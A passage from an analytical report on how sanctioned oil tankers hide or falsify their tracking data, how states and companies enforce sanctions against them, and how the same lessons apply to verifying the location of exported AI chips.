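Venezuela had the smallest trade of the three exporters. According to S&P Global, its crude exports averaged 711,000 barrels a day in 2025, mostly to China, with some going to the United States under waivers. The same port could therefore load a lawful cargo one day and a sanctioned one the next, and AIS data alone would not distinguish them. Exports stopped for a time after the US intervention in Venezuela.

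*The Shape of Putins Shadows* (New Strategy Center, 2026) says Russia's operators copied three methods from Iran's: indirect routes to disguise where a voyage began, ship-to-ship transfers to obscure the source of the cargo, and false AIS data to hide port calls. GeoGarage (2022) reports that Global Fishing Watch had already found tankers carrying Venezuelan crude falsifying their positions before it identified the first Russian-flagged case.

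| | Iran | Venezuela | North Korea | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direction | Exports | Exports | Imports | Exports |
| Main restriction | US sanctions, and a US blockade in 2026 | US sanctions, with waivers | UN sanctions | Western embargo, price cap and sanctions on individual ships |
| Main trading partners | China | China; the United States under waivers | Ships that hand over oil at sea | China, India and Turkey |
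| What operators most need to hide | The oil's origin | The oil's origin, if no waiver covers it | The ship's identity and the delivery | Contact with sanctioned ships; in the Black Sea, the ship's position |

Some tankers also carry oil from more than one sanctioned country, so adding up separate counts for each country can include the same tanker twice. In early 2026, for example, the US Coast Guard seized Russian shadow-fleet tankers that were carrying Venezuelan and Iranian oil.

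### Why much Russian oil moved with AIS on

After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Western governments wanted to reduce Russia's oil income while keeping its oil on the market. Russia supplied 11 to 13% of the world's oil, and a sudden loss would have raised prices everywhere. As a compromise, the G7 countries and their partners placed an embargo on Russian oil but allowed their companies to insure and ship it to other countries if the buyer paid no more than a fixed price (Kaca and Pastucha, 2026, *Russia's Shadow Fleet under Pressure*).

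Under these rules, a tanker with Western insurance could lawfully carry Russian oil to India if the oil was sold at or below the price cap. The cap did not apply if the owner, insurer and other service providers were all outside the coalition. Whether a voyage breached the cap therefore depended on the oil's price and on who provided the services. Ships do not broadcast this information, so AIS would show the same voyage whether or not it breached the cap.

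Russia avoided the oil price cap mainly by changing who owned and insured the ships. CREA (2024), an energy and air pollution research organisation, found that shadow tankers carried 72% of Russia's seaborne crude in the first eight months of 2024, up from 22% in the same months of 2022. These percentages measure how much oil moved outside Western services, not how often the tankers hid their tracks.

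Sellers could also hide the oil's true price in the paperwork, which even an accurate AIS track would not expose. Russian exporters usually quote their main customers a price that includes delivery, so they could overstate the freight cost to make the oil itself look cheaper, according to S&P Global. Suppose a buyer pays $70 a barrel delivered, the true freight cost is $7 and the cap is $60. The oil cost $63 at the Russian port, which is above the cap. If the documents list freight as $12, the price at the port appears to be $58, which is below the cap.

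Even tankers on sanctions lists sometimes sailed openly. In July 2024, Fortune (2024) reported that only three of 53 sanctioned tankers had definitely loaded cargo since their listing. Each took about a million barrels from Novorossiysk, and AIS tracked all three as they left the Black Sea. That count would miss a tanker that loaded secretly, but it shows that some operators saw no need to hide. Others did go silent. Four of the tankers belonging to Sovcomflot, Russia's state shipping company, sailed for the Black Sea after new sanctions in February 2024 and stopped transmitting, according to Lloyd's List Intelligence's *Where do Russia’s sanctioned vessels continue to trade?*

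### When falsification paid

Tankers that were not yet on a sanctions list had the most to gain from falsifying their positions. In November 2025, S&P Global put the cost of shipping 140,000 tonnes of Russian crude from the Black Sea to western India at $50.71 a tonne, or about $7.1 million for the voyage. A shipbroker told S&P that an unsanctioned tanker could charge 30% more because it carried less legal risk for the buyer. On those figures, staying off the sanctions list was worth about $2.1 million a voyage.

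An unsanctioned tanker could lose its clean record by openly meeting a sanctioned ship. In Nakhodka Bay, on Russia's Pacific coast, tankers that were not under US sanctions disabled or falsified their AIS while exchanging oil with ships that were, according to Infomarine. The cargo then went to China. Because the meeting was hidden, a refinery could receive the oil from a ship with no visible link to a sanctioned one.

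Kaca and Pastucha found that Russia alternated between compliant and non-compliant shipping, at times using Western shipowners to keep exports steady. An operator who can carry a cargo lawfully when prices are low has less reason to pay for deception than one whose oil few ports may accept.

### How many ships are in the shadow fleet?

A tanker can belong to the shadow fleet without falsifying its AIS data, because most definitions concern ownership and insurance. Lloyd's List, for example, counts ships that are at least 15 years old and have obscure ownership and no known insurance, according to SourceMaterial's *Dark Water*.

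The IMO's definition of the shadow fleet depends more on conduct. *THE SHADOW FLEET*, a pseudonymous review (Beefeater Fella, 2026), explains that the definition covers ships that operate illegally to avoid sanctions, safety rules or insurance costs. It includes ships that turn off AIS or LRIT without a legitimate safety or security reason.

The published counts differ for similar reasons. Windward, a maritime intelligence company, counts 1,229 ships, according to h.ua's *Щонайменше 12 танкерів «тіньового флоту» РФ у Чорному морі синхронно підробляли координати* (2026). Ukraine's military intelligence service lists more in War & Sanctions' *Marine vessels*, but that list covers much more than oil shipping.

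| Estimate | Date | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| 561 Russian ships (S&P Global) | September 2025 | Ships that Russia controls and uses to bypass the price cap |
| 170 Iranian ships (S&P Global) | September 2025 | Iran's shadow fleet |
| About 700 (Kaca and Pastucha) | April 2026 | Ageing tankers dedicated to Russian oil, with opaque ownership and insurers outside the G7 |
| 1,229 (Windward, a vendor) | October 2026 | Shadow-fleet ships able to carry over 20,000 tonnes; more than three-quarters are under US, UK or EU sanctions |
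| 1,488 (War & Sanctions) | October 2026 | Vessels that carry weapons or stolen Ukrainian goods, or help to evade sanctions |
| Up to 750 (Hastings and colleagues) | September 2026 | North Korea's fleet |

The estimates of 561 and about 700 are the most useful for understanding how Russia exports its oil, because they cover ships that carry it. Windward's figure is better for judging how many large ships a bank or port should check. The Ukrainian list is too broad for either purpose.

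The Middle East Institute estimates that sanctioned crude takes up 18% of the world's tanker capacity but makes up only 6 to 7% of crude flows. Long detours and transfers probably explain part of the difference, since they keep a ship busy for longer with each cargo. Waiting for buyers probably does too, as about 300 million barrels were sitting unsold on shadow tankers.

### How often these tankers falsify their tracks

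No one appears to have published the share of sanctioned tankers' voyages that include a tracking gap or a false position. The nearest figures come from companies that sell tracking data. Lloyd's List Intelligence counts more than 50 shadow-fleet ships a month broadcasting false positions off Malaysia, near a hub for transferring sanctioned oil. Fifty ships would be about 4% of the 1,229 that Windward counts in the shadow fleet, but the Lloyd's figure covers only one area, and the two companies may define the fleet differently.

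AXSMarine, another data company, put the "dark fleet" at about 20% of the shadow fleet in 2024, according to Riviera. If "dark" here means ships that hide their AIS, about four-fifths of the shadow fleet did not hide it, which would fit the evidence that much Russian oil moved openly. But these companies' customers pay them to find hidden ships, and outsiders cannot easily check the tracks behind their totals.

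A simple count of false positions can also greatly overstate deliberate falsification. Six of eight sanctioned tankers lying idle off Port Said, Egypt, in 2024 had recently appeared to be on the tarmac at Beirut airport. Interference is a much better explanation than deliberate falsification, because counterfeit satellite signals often make many ships appear at the same airport, and an idle tanker has little to gain from such an implausible position. Counting the six as deliberate would give a falsification rate of 75%.

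### Twelve tankers in the Black Sea

In October 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that an investigation by Lloyd's List Intelligence and University College London had found at least 12 sanctioned Russian tankers in the Black Sea broadcasting fixed positions while they were hundreds of miles away. The coordinates did not drift, and the tankers seemed to be using identical devices. Six of them showed two positions at once.

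On 27 August the Russian-flagged *Pirop*, one of the six, appeared near the Bosphorus and about 800 kilometres away along the Turkish coast at the same time. FleetLeaks' *Russia's Shadow Fleet Fakes Ship Locations to Evade Drones* (2026) explains that Turkey requires ships in the strait to broadcast their positions. Some tankers therefore switched on an accurate signal for the passage while the false one continued.

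The double positions help to rule out other causes. Counterfeit satellite navigation signals would normally give a ship a single wrong position rather than a true and a false one together. Two ships sharing an MMSI could also produce two positions, but a real second ship would drift or move. False data added ashore is harder to rule out. Investigators could test for it by checking which antennas and satellites received the frozen messages, but neither FleetLeaks nor h.ua mentions doing so. If the tankers did carry identical devices, the false signals probably came from the ships.

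The false positions also shared a time, 08:13 UTC. The h.ua article says in one place that the positions froze then, and in another that the frozen messages arrived then. If the tankers' positions froze at that minute on different days, a shared setting in the equipment was probably the cause. A single command or failure could also explain it if they all froze on the same day.

Ollie Ballinger, who worked on the investigation, thinks the shared behaviour points to a coordinated scheme. Identical devices alone would be weak evidence of this, because separate operators could have bought the same product. But nearly all the tankers had also moved to the Russian flag within the past year, and most had nets or metal frames to protect them from drones. Coordination is therefore likely, though these facts do not show who organised it.

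### Hiding from drones or from sanctions

A tanker that broadcasts a false position hundreds of miles away can mislead drone operators looking for a target and officials looking for sanctioned oil. Bridget Diakun of Lloyd's List Intelligence says this behaviour is new among sanctioned tankers in the area. She thinks it is probably part of Russia's effort to protect its ships from Ukrainian attacks and tougher EU action.

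Drones were a real danger. Ukraine's security service struck the tankers *Virat* and *Kairos* off the Turkish coast in November 2025, and in late September 2026 Ukraine said it had hit more than 300 Russian vessels in 11 weeks. Shipowners were also demanding more money for the risk of loading in the Black Sea, according to S&P Global's *Russian shadow fleet premiums widen amid Black Sea risk, Baltic cargo constraints* (2026).

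Fear of attack better explains most of what the 12 tankers did. They were already under sanctions and mostly flew Russia's flag, so a false position could do little to make them look legitimate. They had also fitted protection against drones. Tankers such as the *Pirop* broadcast their true positions in the Bosphorus, where any official or journalist could see them leaving the Black Sea.

Sanctions may still have been a secondary reason. A true position in the Bosphorus does not show which port a tanker has come from, and some buyers may prefer not to know. According to UNITED24 Media, the Ukrainian navy's spokesperson, Dmytro Pletenchuk, similarly said in January 2026 that Russia used counterfeit GPS signals in the Black Sea both to confuse Ukrainian monitoring and to shield tankers and their crews from the consequences of carrying sanctioned oil. Pletenchuk speaks for one side in the war,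 but the two aims are compatible.

A tanker's behaviour elsewhere could help show whether its operator fears drones or sanctions. An operator who fears drones would probably hide the ship whenever it is within their range, whether full or empty, and stop once it leaves. One who fears sanctions would probably hide port calls and transfers in any sea. The tankers in Nakhodka Bay fit the sanctions pattern, since they hid meetings with sanctioned ships thousands of miles from the fighting.

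It can be unclear why a particular tanker disappeared from tracking services. The *Aframax Rio*, a Liberian-flagged tanker that had called at Russian Black Sea ports, caught fire near Sochi on 6 October 2026 after weeks off tracking services. Ukraine had sanctioned the ship but the US and UK had not, according to The Insider's *Oil tanker linked to Russia’s “shadow fleet” catches fire near Sochi* (2026). Its operator may have feared a Ukrainian attack or wanted to avoid US and UK sanctions.

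### What the Iran war changed

The 2026 war between Iran and the United States and Israel gave lawful tankers a strong reason to switch off their AIS too. Iranian threats and fighting had largely halted traffic through the Strait of Hormuz in March, but the Greek shipowner George Prokopiou sent at least five tankers through with AIS off, according to FleetLeaks' *Russian 'Dark Fleet' Exploits AIS to Evade Sanctions* (2026). Such passages were lucrative, with daily earnings for the biggest crude tankers reaching $400,000 by 2 March and $1.41 million by 9 October.

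The war also changed the incentives for carrying Russian oil. Kaca and Pastucha report that Russia's income rose because Asian demand increased and the United States temporarily eased some of its sanctions. Operators carrying cargoes that the easing covered had less reason to hide from US authorities.

The war probably worsened the GNSS spoofing that Raymaker and colleagues had already found near Hormuz, since fighting had the same effect off Gaza. The war also made it harder to tell why a ship had stopped transmitting its position.

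An AIS gap is useful evidence only if lawful ships seldom have one. Suppose 100 tankers pass through a strait, 20 of them carrying sanctioned oil, and 16 of those 20 switch off their AIS. In peacetime, if only two of the 80 lawful tankers also switch off, 16 of the 18 ships with a gap, or 89%, are carrying sanctioned oil. If the danger of attack leads 40 of the lawful tankers to switch off, the share falls to 16 out of 56, or 29%, even though the smugglers behave as before.

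## From a suspicious track to a penalty

On 1 December 2026, Spanish naval personnel boarded the *Soufia 1*, an oil tanker already on the EU's sanctions list, in the Arabian Sea. The boarding confirmed that the ship had no valid flag, but the naval force then let it sail on. gCaptain's *EU Releases Stateless Shadow Fleet Tanker Following Landmark Indian Ocean Boarding* (2026) explains that the power to check a ship's nationality does not automatically include the power to seize it over sanctions. The authorities knew the ship's identity, position and invalid flag, but to penalise it they also needed jurisdiction and an offence they could prove.

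### Building a case

Suppose a tanker's AIS signal stops near an embargoed port and returns four days later. An investigator must first establish which ship it was by checking the IMO number and comparing the hull in satellite images with earlier photographs.

The investigator then has to rule out poor reception, a broken unit, interference and a lawful switch-off. If the crew claims to have switched AIS off for safety, the lack of an entry in the ship's log would count against them.

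Even a deliberate and unjustified gap proves only that the crew broke the duty to keep AIS on. To prove a sanctions offence, a prosecutor must also show what the tanker loaded, where the oil came from, and that the law applies to the people involved. A fisheries prosecutor usually has to show that the vessel was fishing and had no permission to fish there.

The evidence an authority needs depends on the action it wants to take. About one in seven of the gaps that Welch and colleagues' classifier flags is probably innocent. That error rate is acceptable for choosing which vessels to inspect, since an honest captain loses only a few hours, but it is too high for taking away a licence.

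On 6 December 2023, the IMO adopted resolution A.1192(33) on the shadow fleet, urging governments and others "to promote actions to prevent illegal operations in the maritime sector" (title as given in Lloyd's Register, *NCSR 11 Summary Report*, 2024). The resolution's definition of the shadow fleet includes ships that switch off AIS or LRIT without a legitimate safety or security reason, so a tracking gap alone does not prove that a ship belongs to the fleet.

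The resolution calls on port States to inspect a ship more thoroughly and notify its flag State when they learn that the ship has deliberately hidden itself. These are recommendations, so the resolution creates no offence or penalty of its own.

### Which State may act

| | Against a fishing vessel | Against a tanker carrying sanctioned oil |
|---|---|---|
| Flag State | Inspect it anywhere at sea, fine the owner, withdraw its licence or registration | Check its LRIT reports, fine the owner, withdraw its registration |
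| Coastal State | Board, arrest and prosecute for illegal fishing in the EEZ | Enforce pollution and safety rules, with limited power over a ship that is only passing through |
| Port State | Inspect the catch and records; refuse entry, landing or fuel | Inspect and detain over safety or documents; seize if national law allows |

On the high seas, normally only a ship's flag State has jurisdiction over it. Some registries set strict rules. For example, the Isle of Man Ship Registry's *Long Range Identification and Tracking of Ships* requires uninterrupted LRIT transmission except in listed circumstances. But registries earn fees from the ships they accept, and a strict registry may lose ships to a more lenient one.

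A coastal State can arrest a foreign trawler for fishing illegally 150 miles from shore, but a tanker carrying sanctioned oil may pass freely through the same waters. Malaysia's transport minister, Anthony Loke, has said his country regulates oil transfers within its port limits but cannot enforce its rules farther out, according to FleetLeaks' *Russia Absorbs Shadow Fleet Tankers at Record Pace* (2026).

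That seems to understate a coastal State's powers. *Guidance for Shipping and Maritime Stakeholders* (2025), from the US Treasury's sanctions office (OFAC), cites a treaty rule that tankers must give 48 hours' notice before transferring oil in a State's territorial sea or EEZ. A coastal State could act against a tanker that gave no notice, even if the State did not recognise the sanctions. India has also addressed missing signals directly, through an order that imposes a duty on the master of any ship whose AIS is off or not working in Indian waters, according to the Marshall Islands Maritime Administrator's *Non-Operational Automatic Identification System on Ships in Indian Waters* (2022).

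The law of the sea allows a patrol ship to pursue a fleeing poacher onto the high seas if the pursuit began in the coastal State's waters and continues without a break. A storm ended Argentina's pursuit of the squid jigger *Lu Rong Yuan Yu 668*, so the coast guard could no longer arrest the vessel on the high seas.

Port States have the most practical power, because the ship is already in their port. RISK4SEA's *Guidelines for PSC related to LRIT* directs inspectors to check the ship's log for periods when LRIT was off and whether the crew reported them to the flag State. An inspector then judges whether the faults are serious enough to detain the ship. Port inspections help little against tankers that deliver only to countries that do not apply the sanctions.

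### Penalties for fishing vessels

Fishing vessels have to land their catch somewhere, so ports are a cheap place to enforce the rules. Under the Port State Measures Agreement, a UN treaty in force since 2016, member countries must refuse entry to a foreign vessel if they have sufficient proof that it has engaged in IUU fishing, or admit it only for inspection. They can also stop it from landing fish, refuelling or using other port services. An inspector can compare the vessel's track with its logbook and the fish in its hold. If the logbook places the catch outside a closed area but the track shows the vessel moving back and forth at fishing speed inside it, the captain has to explain the difference.

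Tracking data was decisive in the case of the *Marshalls 203*, a tuna purse seiner. In 2015 its track showed that it had fished in the Phoenix Islands Protected Area, which Kiribati had closed to commercial fishing at the start of that year. The owner agreed to pay about $2 million. The closure made the track unusually strong evidence, since no licence could have allowed the fishing. By contrast, the *Oyang 77*'s many earlier AIS gaps led to no known penalty.

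Under the EU's points system, an owner can lose a fishing licence, which may cost more than a fine because it ends the income from the fishery. Regional fisheries bodies also keep blacklists of vessels caught in IUU fishing, and their members refuse these vessels licences and port services.

Blacklisting can make enforcement harder, because a vessel that has lost access to lawful ports and fisheries has little reason to keep broadcasting AIS. Kroodsma and colleagues found that few blacklisted vessels broadcast it, though some of the others may have been scrapped or idle.

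### When a warship may board a ship without a flag

Article 110 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea (UNCLOS) lets a warship stop a foreign merchant ship on the high seas if there are reasonable grounds to suspect that it has no nationality. A ship that flies a flag without a valid registration can be stopped on this ground. The boarding party examines the ship's papers and may search further if suspicion remains. If the suspicion proves unfounded and the ship did nothing to justify it, the owner is entitled to compensation for any loss.

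AIS can help provide these grounds. According to OFAC, the IMO's ship database records a ship's flag as false if a registry reports that it has removed the ship from its register but the ship still flies its flag or broadcasts it over AIS. Naval officers can therefore compare a ship's broadcast with the registry's records before they board. Nearly 40 IMO member States have reported that ships used their flags without permission.

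The outcome of a boarding depends mainly on national law. On the *Soufia 1*, a tanker with 24 crew and no cargo, the Spanish team photographed the ship's documents, and further checks confirmed that it was flagless. According to *Flag Verification Boarding Conducted by Operation Atalanta Forces*, a statement by the EU's naval force (EUNAVFOR), such boardings can lead to sanctions or a warning to the authorities at the next port. That could still cause the owner trouble, but it leaves the next step to a government that may not want to act.

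### The *Bella 1*

In January 2026 US forces seized the *Bella 1*, an old tanker heading north through the Atlantic from the direction of Venezuela, after pursuing it for weeks. According to *Sanctions* (Johnson, 2026), the crew painted a Russian flag on the hull during the chase. Russia added the tanker to its register, asked the United States to stop and sent a naval vessel. The US authorities had obtained a warrant under American laws against supporting terrorism, and went ahead with the seizure.

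A US warrant does not normally authorise the seizure of another country's ship on the high seas, so the flag's status was crucial. According to RUSI's *Is the Shadow Fleet Rallying ‘Round the Russian Flag?*, the US and British governments maintain that the registration could not take effect during the pursuit. Russia says the seizure broke international law.

UNCLOS forbids a ship to change its flag during a voyage unless its ownership or registry has really changed. The central question in the dispute is therefore whether Russia's hurried registration of the tanker was a real change. Even if it was not, the boarding needed a legal basis, such as the tanker having no valid flag when the pursuit began.

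A US Coast Guard cutter followed the ship and British aircraft provided surveillance, so the pursuers could track it without relying on its AIS broadcasts. A record of past voyages could have supported the claim that the tanker had carried oil for a sanctioned group. But the governments' public argument has been about the ship's flag, and no AIS record could settle that.

### The *Smyrtos*

The *Smyrtos*, a 244-metre tanker under British and EU sanctions, left the Russian port of Ust-Luga carrying crude oil on 5 June 2026. It declared Port Said, Egypt, as its destination, according to The Maritime Executive's *Britain Seizes its First Shadow Fleet Tanker* (2026). It had passed through the English Channel before without being stopped, but this time it had lost its flag. Lloyd's List reports that Cameroon, under diplomatic pressure from the EU, had removed the *Smyrtos* and 35 other shadow-fleet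 ships from its register earlier that month.

British forces tracked the tanker for several days because they suspected its flag was false. On 14 June, Royal Marines boarded it from helicopters 25 miles south of the Isle of Wight, the defence secretary told Parliament (Jarvis, 2026, *Secretary of State for Defence on Russian Shadow Fleet interdiction*). Police arrested a 38-year-old Indian man on suspicion of sanctions offences.

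The legal case has two stages. Article 110 allowed the marines to board the ship and check its flag. If the ship was stateless, Britain could then apply its own law. The UK government's *UK forces intercept Russian shadow fleet vessel for the first time* lists Britain's Russia sanctions regulations and the Policing and Crime Act 2017 as possible powers. gCaptain's *Russia’s Shadow Fleet Meets British Enforcement* concludes that Cameroon's decision made both stages possible.

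The government's press release also places the boarding in UK territorial waters. That appears to be a mistake, because those waters extend only 12 nautical miles from the coast, and Duane Morris' *UK* (2026) places the ship in international waters. Britain has much less power over foreign ships in international waters, so its case depends more heavily on proving that the *Smyrtos* had no flag. British authorities were still trying to prove this in September, according to FleetLeaks' *Russia's Shadow Fleet Evolves Amid Sanctions* (2026), which draws on a Russian news site.

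The navy used tracking to determine where and when to intercept the *Smyrtos*, but neither official account mentions an AIS gap or a false position. The tanker seems to have sailed openly. Diplomacy with a flag registry did more to make it vulnerable to boarding than anything discovered about its route.

Nearly six months later, the tanker was still anchored in Weymouth Bay with its whole cargo of 113,000 tonnes on board, worth about £30 million when Britain seized it. *UK-Seized Shadow Fleet Tanker Still Laden With Russian Oil* (Schuler, 2026) reports that the government has given no date for moving the ship and has not said who would pay to unload the oil. A minister confirmed that it was still the only tanker Britain had intercepted under its new boarding policy (FleetLeaks, *UK Interdicts Only Russian Shadow Fleet Tanker, Smyrtos*, 2026). Other European countries have often released tankers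 once a court had dealt with their irregular papers. France, for example, released one after its owner paid a fine of several million.

### Pressure on insurers, ports and banks

OFAC's April 2025 advisory is meant to stop Iranian oil shipments without boarding ships, by putting pressure on the companies that serve them. Even a shadow tanker needs companies to insure it, supply it and handle payments for its cargo, and many of them would lose a great deal if the United States sanctioned them. Most of the advice says only that companies "should consider" certain checks, but they have reason to follow it because those that don't may be sanctioned. In July 2024 OFAC sanctioned Ascent General Insurance Company, registered in the Seychelles, for insuring ships linked to a network that smuggled Iranian fuel.

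The advisory recommends that flag registries, insurers, charterers, ship managers and port operators consider investigating a ship if its AIS data looks manipulated, or if the ship behaves abnormally in a high-risk area such as the waters off Malaysia and Singapore. If there are other warning signs too, such as a doubtful certificate of origin, companies should check more thoroughly before they provide further services or process a transaction. Registries with access to LRIT data should use it to find out where the ship really was.

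Suppose a tanker disappears from AIS for five days off Malaysia and arrives with papers for Malaysian crude. Its insurer could ask for earlier certificates of origin and a history of its transfers at sea. The buyer could have a laboratory test the oil, since crude from Iranian fields has a recognisable chemical signature. OFAC also suggests contracts that let a company withdraw if a ship repeatedly manipulates its location. The insurer can refuse cover if the answers are unconvincing, without having to prove that the tanker carried Iranian oil.

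The advisory names financial institutions among the businesses at risk but does not list banks among those who should investigate AIS anomalies. A separate advisory from FinCEN, the Treasury bureau that oversees banks' reporting of suspicious activity, describes warning signs of Iranian sanctions evasion, according to JD Supra's *FinCEN Advisory Highlights Iran Sanctions Evasion Red Flags*.

OFAC can also act on evidence of false tracking without a criminal trial. In March 2025 it sanctioned the *Corona Fun*, which had manipulated its AIS data to disguise shipments of Iranian oil.

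Because private companies can act on weaker evidence than a court would accept, honest owners may lose business over a gap they did not cause. The advisory accepts that a ship may switch off AIS for safety, and says the circumstances should be documented and the record shared with charterers and others. This protection became more important in 2026, when the war with Iran gave many lawful tankers good reason to switch off AIS. The advisory was still in use that year, and Baltic Exchange's *US OFAC issues new sanctions and advisory notice on Iranian oil products* directed shipping companies to it.

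### Did sanctions keep tankers from loading?

US sanctions appear to have greatly reduced the amount of Russian oil carried by the tankers they named, at least at first. Brookings' *The fading efficacy of US shadow fleet sanctions* used Bloomberg data on departures from Russian ports to follow 134 of the 216 ships that the United States had sanctioned, most of them on 10 January 2025. The Russian oil these ships carried fell by 80%, from an average of 35 million barrels a month in 2023 and 2024 to 7 million a month in 2025.

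The size and timing of the fall make sanctions the most likely cause. But Brookings measured the oil carried by particular ships, not Russia's total exports, and other tankers may have taken over the cargoes. The method could also exaggerate the fall if the port data relies on AIS, because a tanker that began hiding its visits to Russia after being listed would look as if it had stopped loading.

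Volumes on the sanctioned ships rose again in 2026, most clearly in July. Brookings attributes this to weaker enforcement. The United States had not sanctioned any more of Russia's tankers since January 2025 or punished companies for dealing with those already listed, so buyers were becoming less afraid of being penalized. That is plausible, but the war with Iran had also made oil scarce, which gave buyers more reason to take Russian oil, and RUSI notes that US waivers eased access to Russian oil already at sea.

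British sanctions seem to have had a smaller effect. Tankers on the UK list loaded 28% less oil in the year after their listing, according to government figures reported by Schuler. The government also says Western sanctions have caused about 200 ships to stop trading or lie at anchor. That would be a little over a quarter of the 740 ships Brookings counted on US, EU and UK lists in August, although some of the 200 were old and might have stopped anyway.

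Sanctioned tankers still carried 69% of Russia's seaborne crude exports in October 2026, according to CREA figures that Schuler cites. This shows that many listed ships keep sailing. But the share is a poor measure of whether sanctions are losing effect, because it rises whenever governments add working tankers to their lists, even if no ship changes its behaviour.

### The move to the Russian flag

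Between the beginning of July and early October 2026, 86 ships linked to the shadow fleet moved to the Russian register, about 27 a month, according to Lloyd's List Intelligence figures reported by FleetLeaks. In December 2025, during an earlier wave, 17 joined. After that wave subsided, RUSI's researcher thought Russia was unlikely to take in most of the fleet. The faster pace since July makes that forecast less certain.

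The risk of boarding probably explains much of the change. European countries seized more than a dozen suspected shadow-fleet tankers in 2026, according to gCaptain's *More Than 20 Nations Agree to Step Up Boardings* (2026). But a dozen seizures among 740 sanctioned ships would mean a risk of about one in 60 for each ship, which would frighten few operators.

But almost all the seized ships were suspected of having no valid flag, and FleetLeaks' September article puts the number of flagless tankers carrying Russian oil at only several dozen. If there were 40, a dozen seizures would mean a 30% risk of seizure. A valid flag removed most of that risk. The tracking company Windward found that no falsely flagged tanker loaded Russian oil in the two months to early September.

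On one reading, enforcement is working because it makes the trade more expensive. Sanctioned tankers from the Baltic now often go around the north of Britain or take the Arctic route instead of using the Channel. Windward's findings suggest that even Russian owners once avoided the Russian register because it cost more. Russia also becomes responsible for the safety of old tankers that fly its flag, and RUSI argues that a major oil spill would embarrass a government that wants influence at the IMO.

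The opposing view is that enforcement has driven the ships to the Russian flag, which protects them. A European navy can board a stateless tanker under Article 110, but boarding a properly registered Russian one without Russia's consent could lead to a confrontation with Russian warships, which already escort some tankers. Western governments also lose their influence over the ship's registry and insurer. Reflagging may therefore make these tankers harder to stop, even if they become easier to identify and track because they no longer need a false nationality.

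Both readings are partly right. Boardings and pressure on registries almost eliminated the use of false flags in Russia's oil trade and probably raised costs, but there is much less evidence that they reduced the amount of oil Russia sold. These measures will also be harder to repeat, because they depended on weak registries such as Cameroon's giving in to diplomatic pressure, and Russia's registry will not.

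On 4 December 2026, France, Britain and their allies agreed in Paris to carry out more boardings and inspections, but the agreement created no new power to seize ships. The United States did not sign it. EU Insider's *Europe Agrees to Board More Shadow-Fleet Tankers* reports that the EU's next proposed sanctions package would ban tankers insured in Russia, and that some member States oppose parts of the package. The ban could apply to tankers under any flag, but a State would still need a ground for boarding a Russian-flagged tanker that was only passing its coast.

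## What ship tracking shows about verifying where AI chips are

Officials who control exports of AI chips face much the same problem as those who track sanctioned oil, because a cargo can leave with lawful papers and end up somewhere forbidden. The United States has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China since 2022. In Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) describes the usual way around the rules. A shell company or distributor in a third country, such as Malaysia, imports the chips legally. Someone then relabels them and ships them to China, and the shell company disappears.

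The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency responsible for export controls, has no reliable way to follow a chip after its first export. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) cites an estimate that smugglers brought 100,000 restricted chips into China in 2024, but the figure could range from tens of thousands to a million depending on the assumptions.

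Investigators can have a company's sales records and still not know where the chips are. Megaspeed, a Singapore company, recorded $13.3 billion in contracts involving Nvidia's AI equipment in 2024 and 2025, according to Reuters documents described in Radar Digital's *Jensen Huang testifies in Congress and Nvidia strengthens chip controls* (2026). The records do not prove that any of the equipment reached China, and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

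### The Chip Security Act

The *Chip Security Act* (2025), a bill before the US Congress, would require exporters to equip advanced chips with a way to verify their location. Representative Bill Huizenga and seven colleagues from both parties introduced it in the House on 15 May 2025, a week after the Senate version.

A July 2025 draft of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025) lists several acceptable methods of verifying where chips are, including periodic audits at the buyer's site, periodic certifications by a US-headquartered company that it still controls the chips, and a timed "ping" from a trusted server. The Commerce Department could also accept other methods that establish a chip's location "with significant confidence". *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) points out that one method is enough under the version that a House committee passed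 in 2026. The bill could therefore become law without requiring anyone to measure a chip's location remotely.

The July draft also requires licensed exporters to tell BIS promptly if they obtain credible information that a chip has moved, reached a different user or been tampered with. Tampering includes attempts to disable or spoof the location check. The draft does not direct Commerce to require new hardware, a kill switch that shuts a chip down remotely, or geofencing, which limits what a chip can do outside an approved area.

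The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 42–0 on 26 March 2026, according to the copy of Congress's record in wtfvote.us' *Chip Security Act*. LegiPlex's *US Federal Senate Bill SB1705* shows that the Senate version was still in committee in mid-2026.

Supporters have since tried to attach the bill to the National Defense Authorization Act, an annual defence bill that Congress nearly always passes. In July, an article reproduced in *Tech* (2026), from Senator Banks's office, reported that a package of amendments to the Senate's defence bill would include it. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reported that on 3 December Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled his support for a group of chip bills that committee members want in the final package. The group probably includes the Chip Security Act, which was not yet law.

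The committee's version gives Commerce up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement, so even if Congress passed it in December 2026, the rule might not apply until the end of 2027. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO 2026) expects the work to take the equivalent of ten full-time BIS employees and cost $12 million over 2026–2031.

### How a timed reply limits a chip's distance

Delay-based location verification times a chip's signed reply to a server at a known place to work out the maximum distance between them. AI Frontiers explains that GPS is unsuitable because its signals often cannot get through data centre walls and anyone with the right transmitter can counterfeit them.

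The server, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number and starts a clock. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends back the signature. The landmark stops the clock when the signature arrives, then checks it. A correct signature shows that the reply came from a holder of that chip's key. Because the number is new each time, nobody can prepare the reply in advance.

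Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, and no signal can go faster. The signal has to travel both ways, so

maximum distance = 300 km × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2

A reply that takes 5 milliseconds puts the chip within 750 kilometres of the landmark. A limit of 500 kilometres would be more realistic, because signals in optical fibre travel at about two-thirds of the speed of light, but only the 750-kilometre limit holds for every route the signal could take.

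Suppose an exporter has a licence to send chips to a data centre in Johor, in southern Malaysia, and a landmark in Singapore receives a reply from one of the chips in 5 milliseconds. Shenzhen, where market vendors have sold restricted chips, is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a reply from there would take at least 17 milliseconds. The chip therefore cannot be in Shenzhen, but it could be in a nearby part of Indonesia. Using more landmarks narrows the area, because each one limits how far away the chip can be.

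The time that a landmark measures is

travel time + network delay + signing time + any deliberate delay

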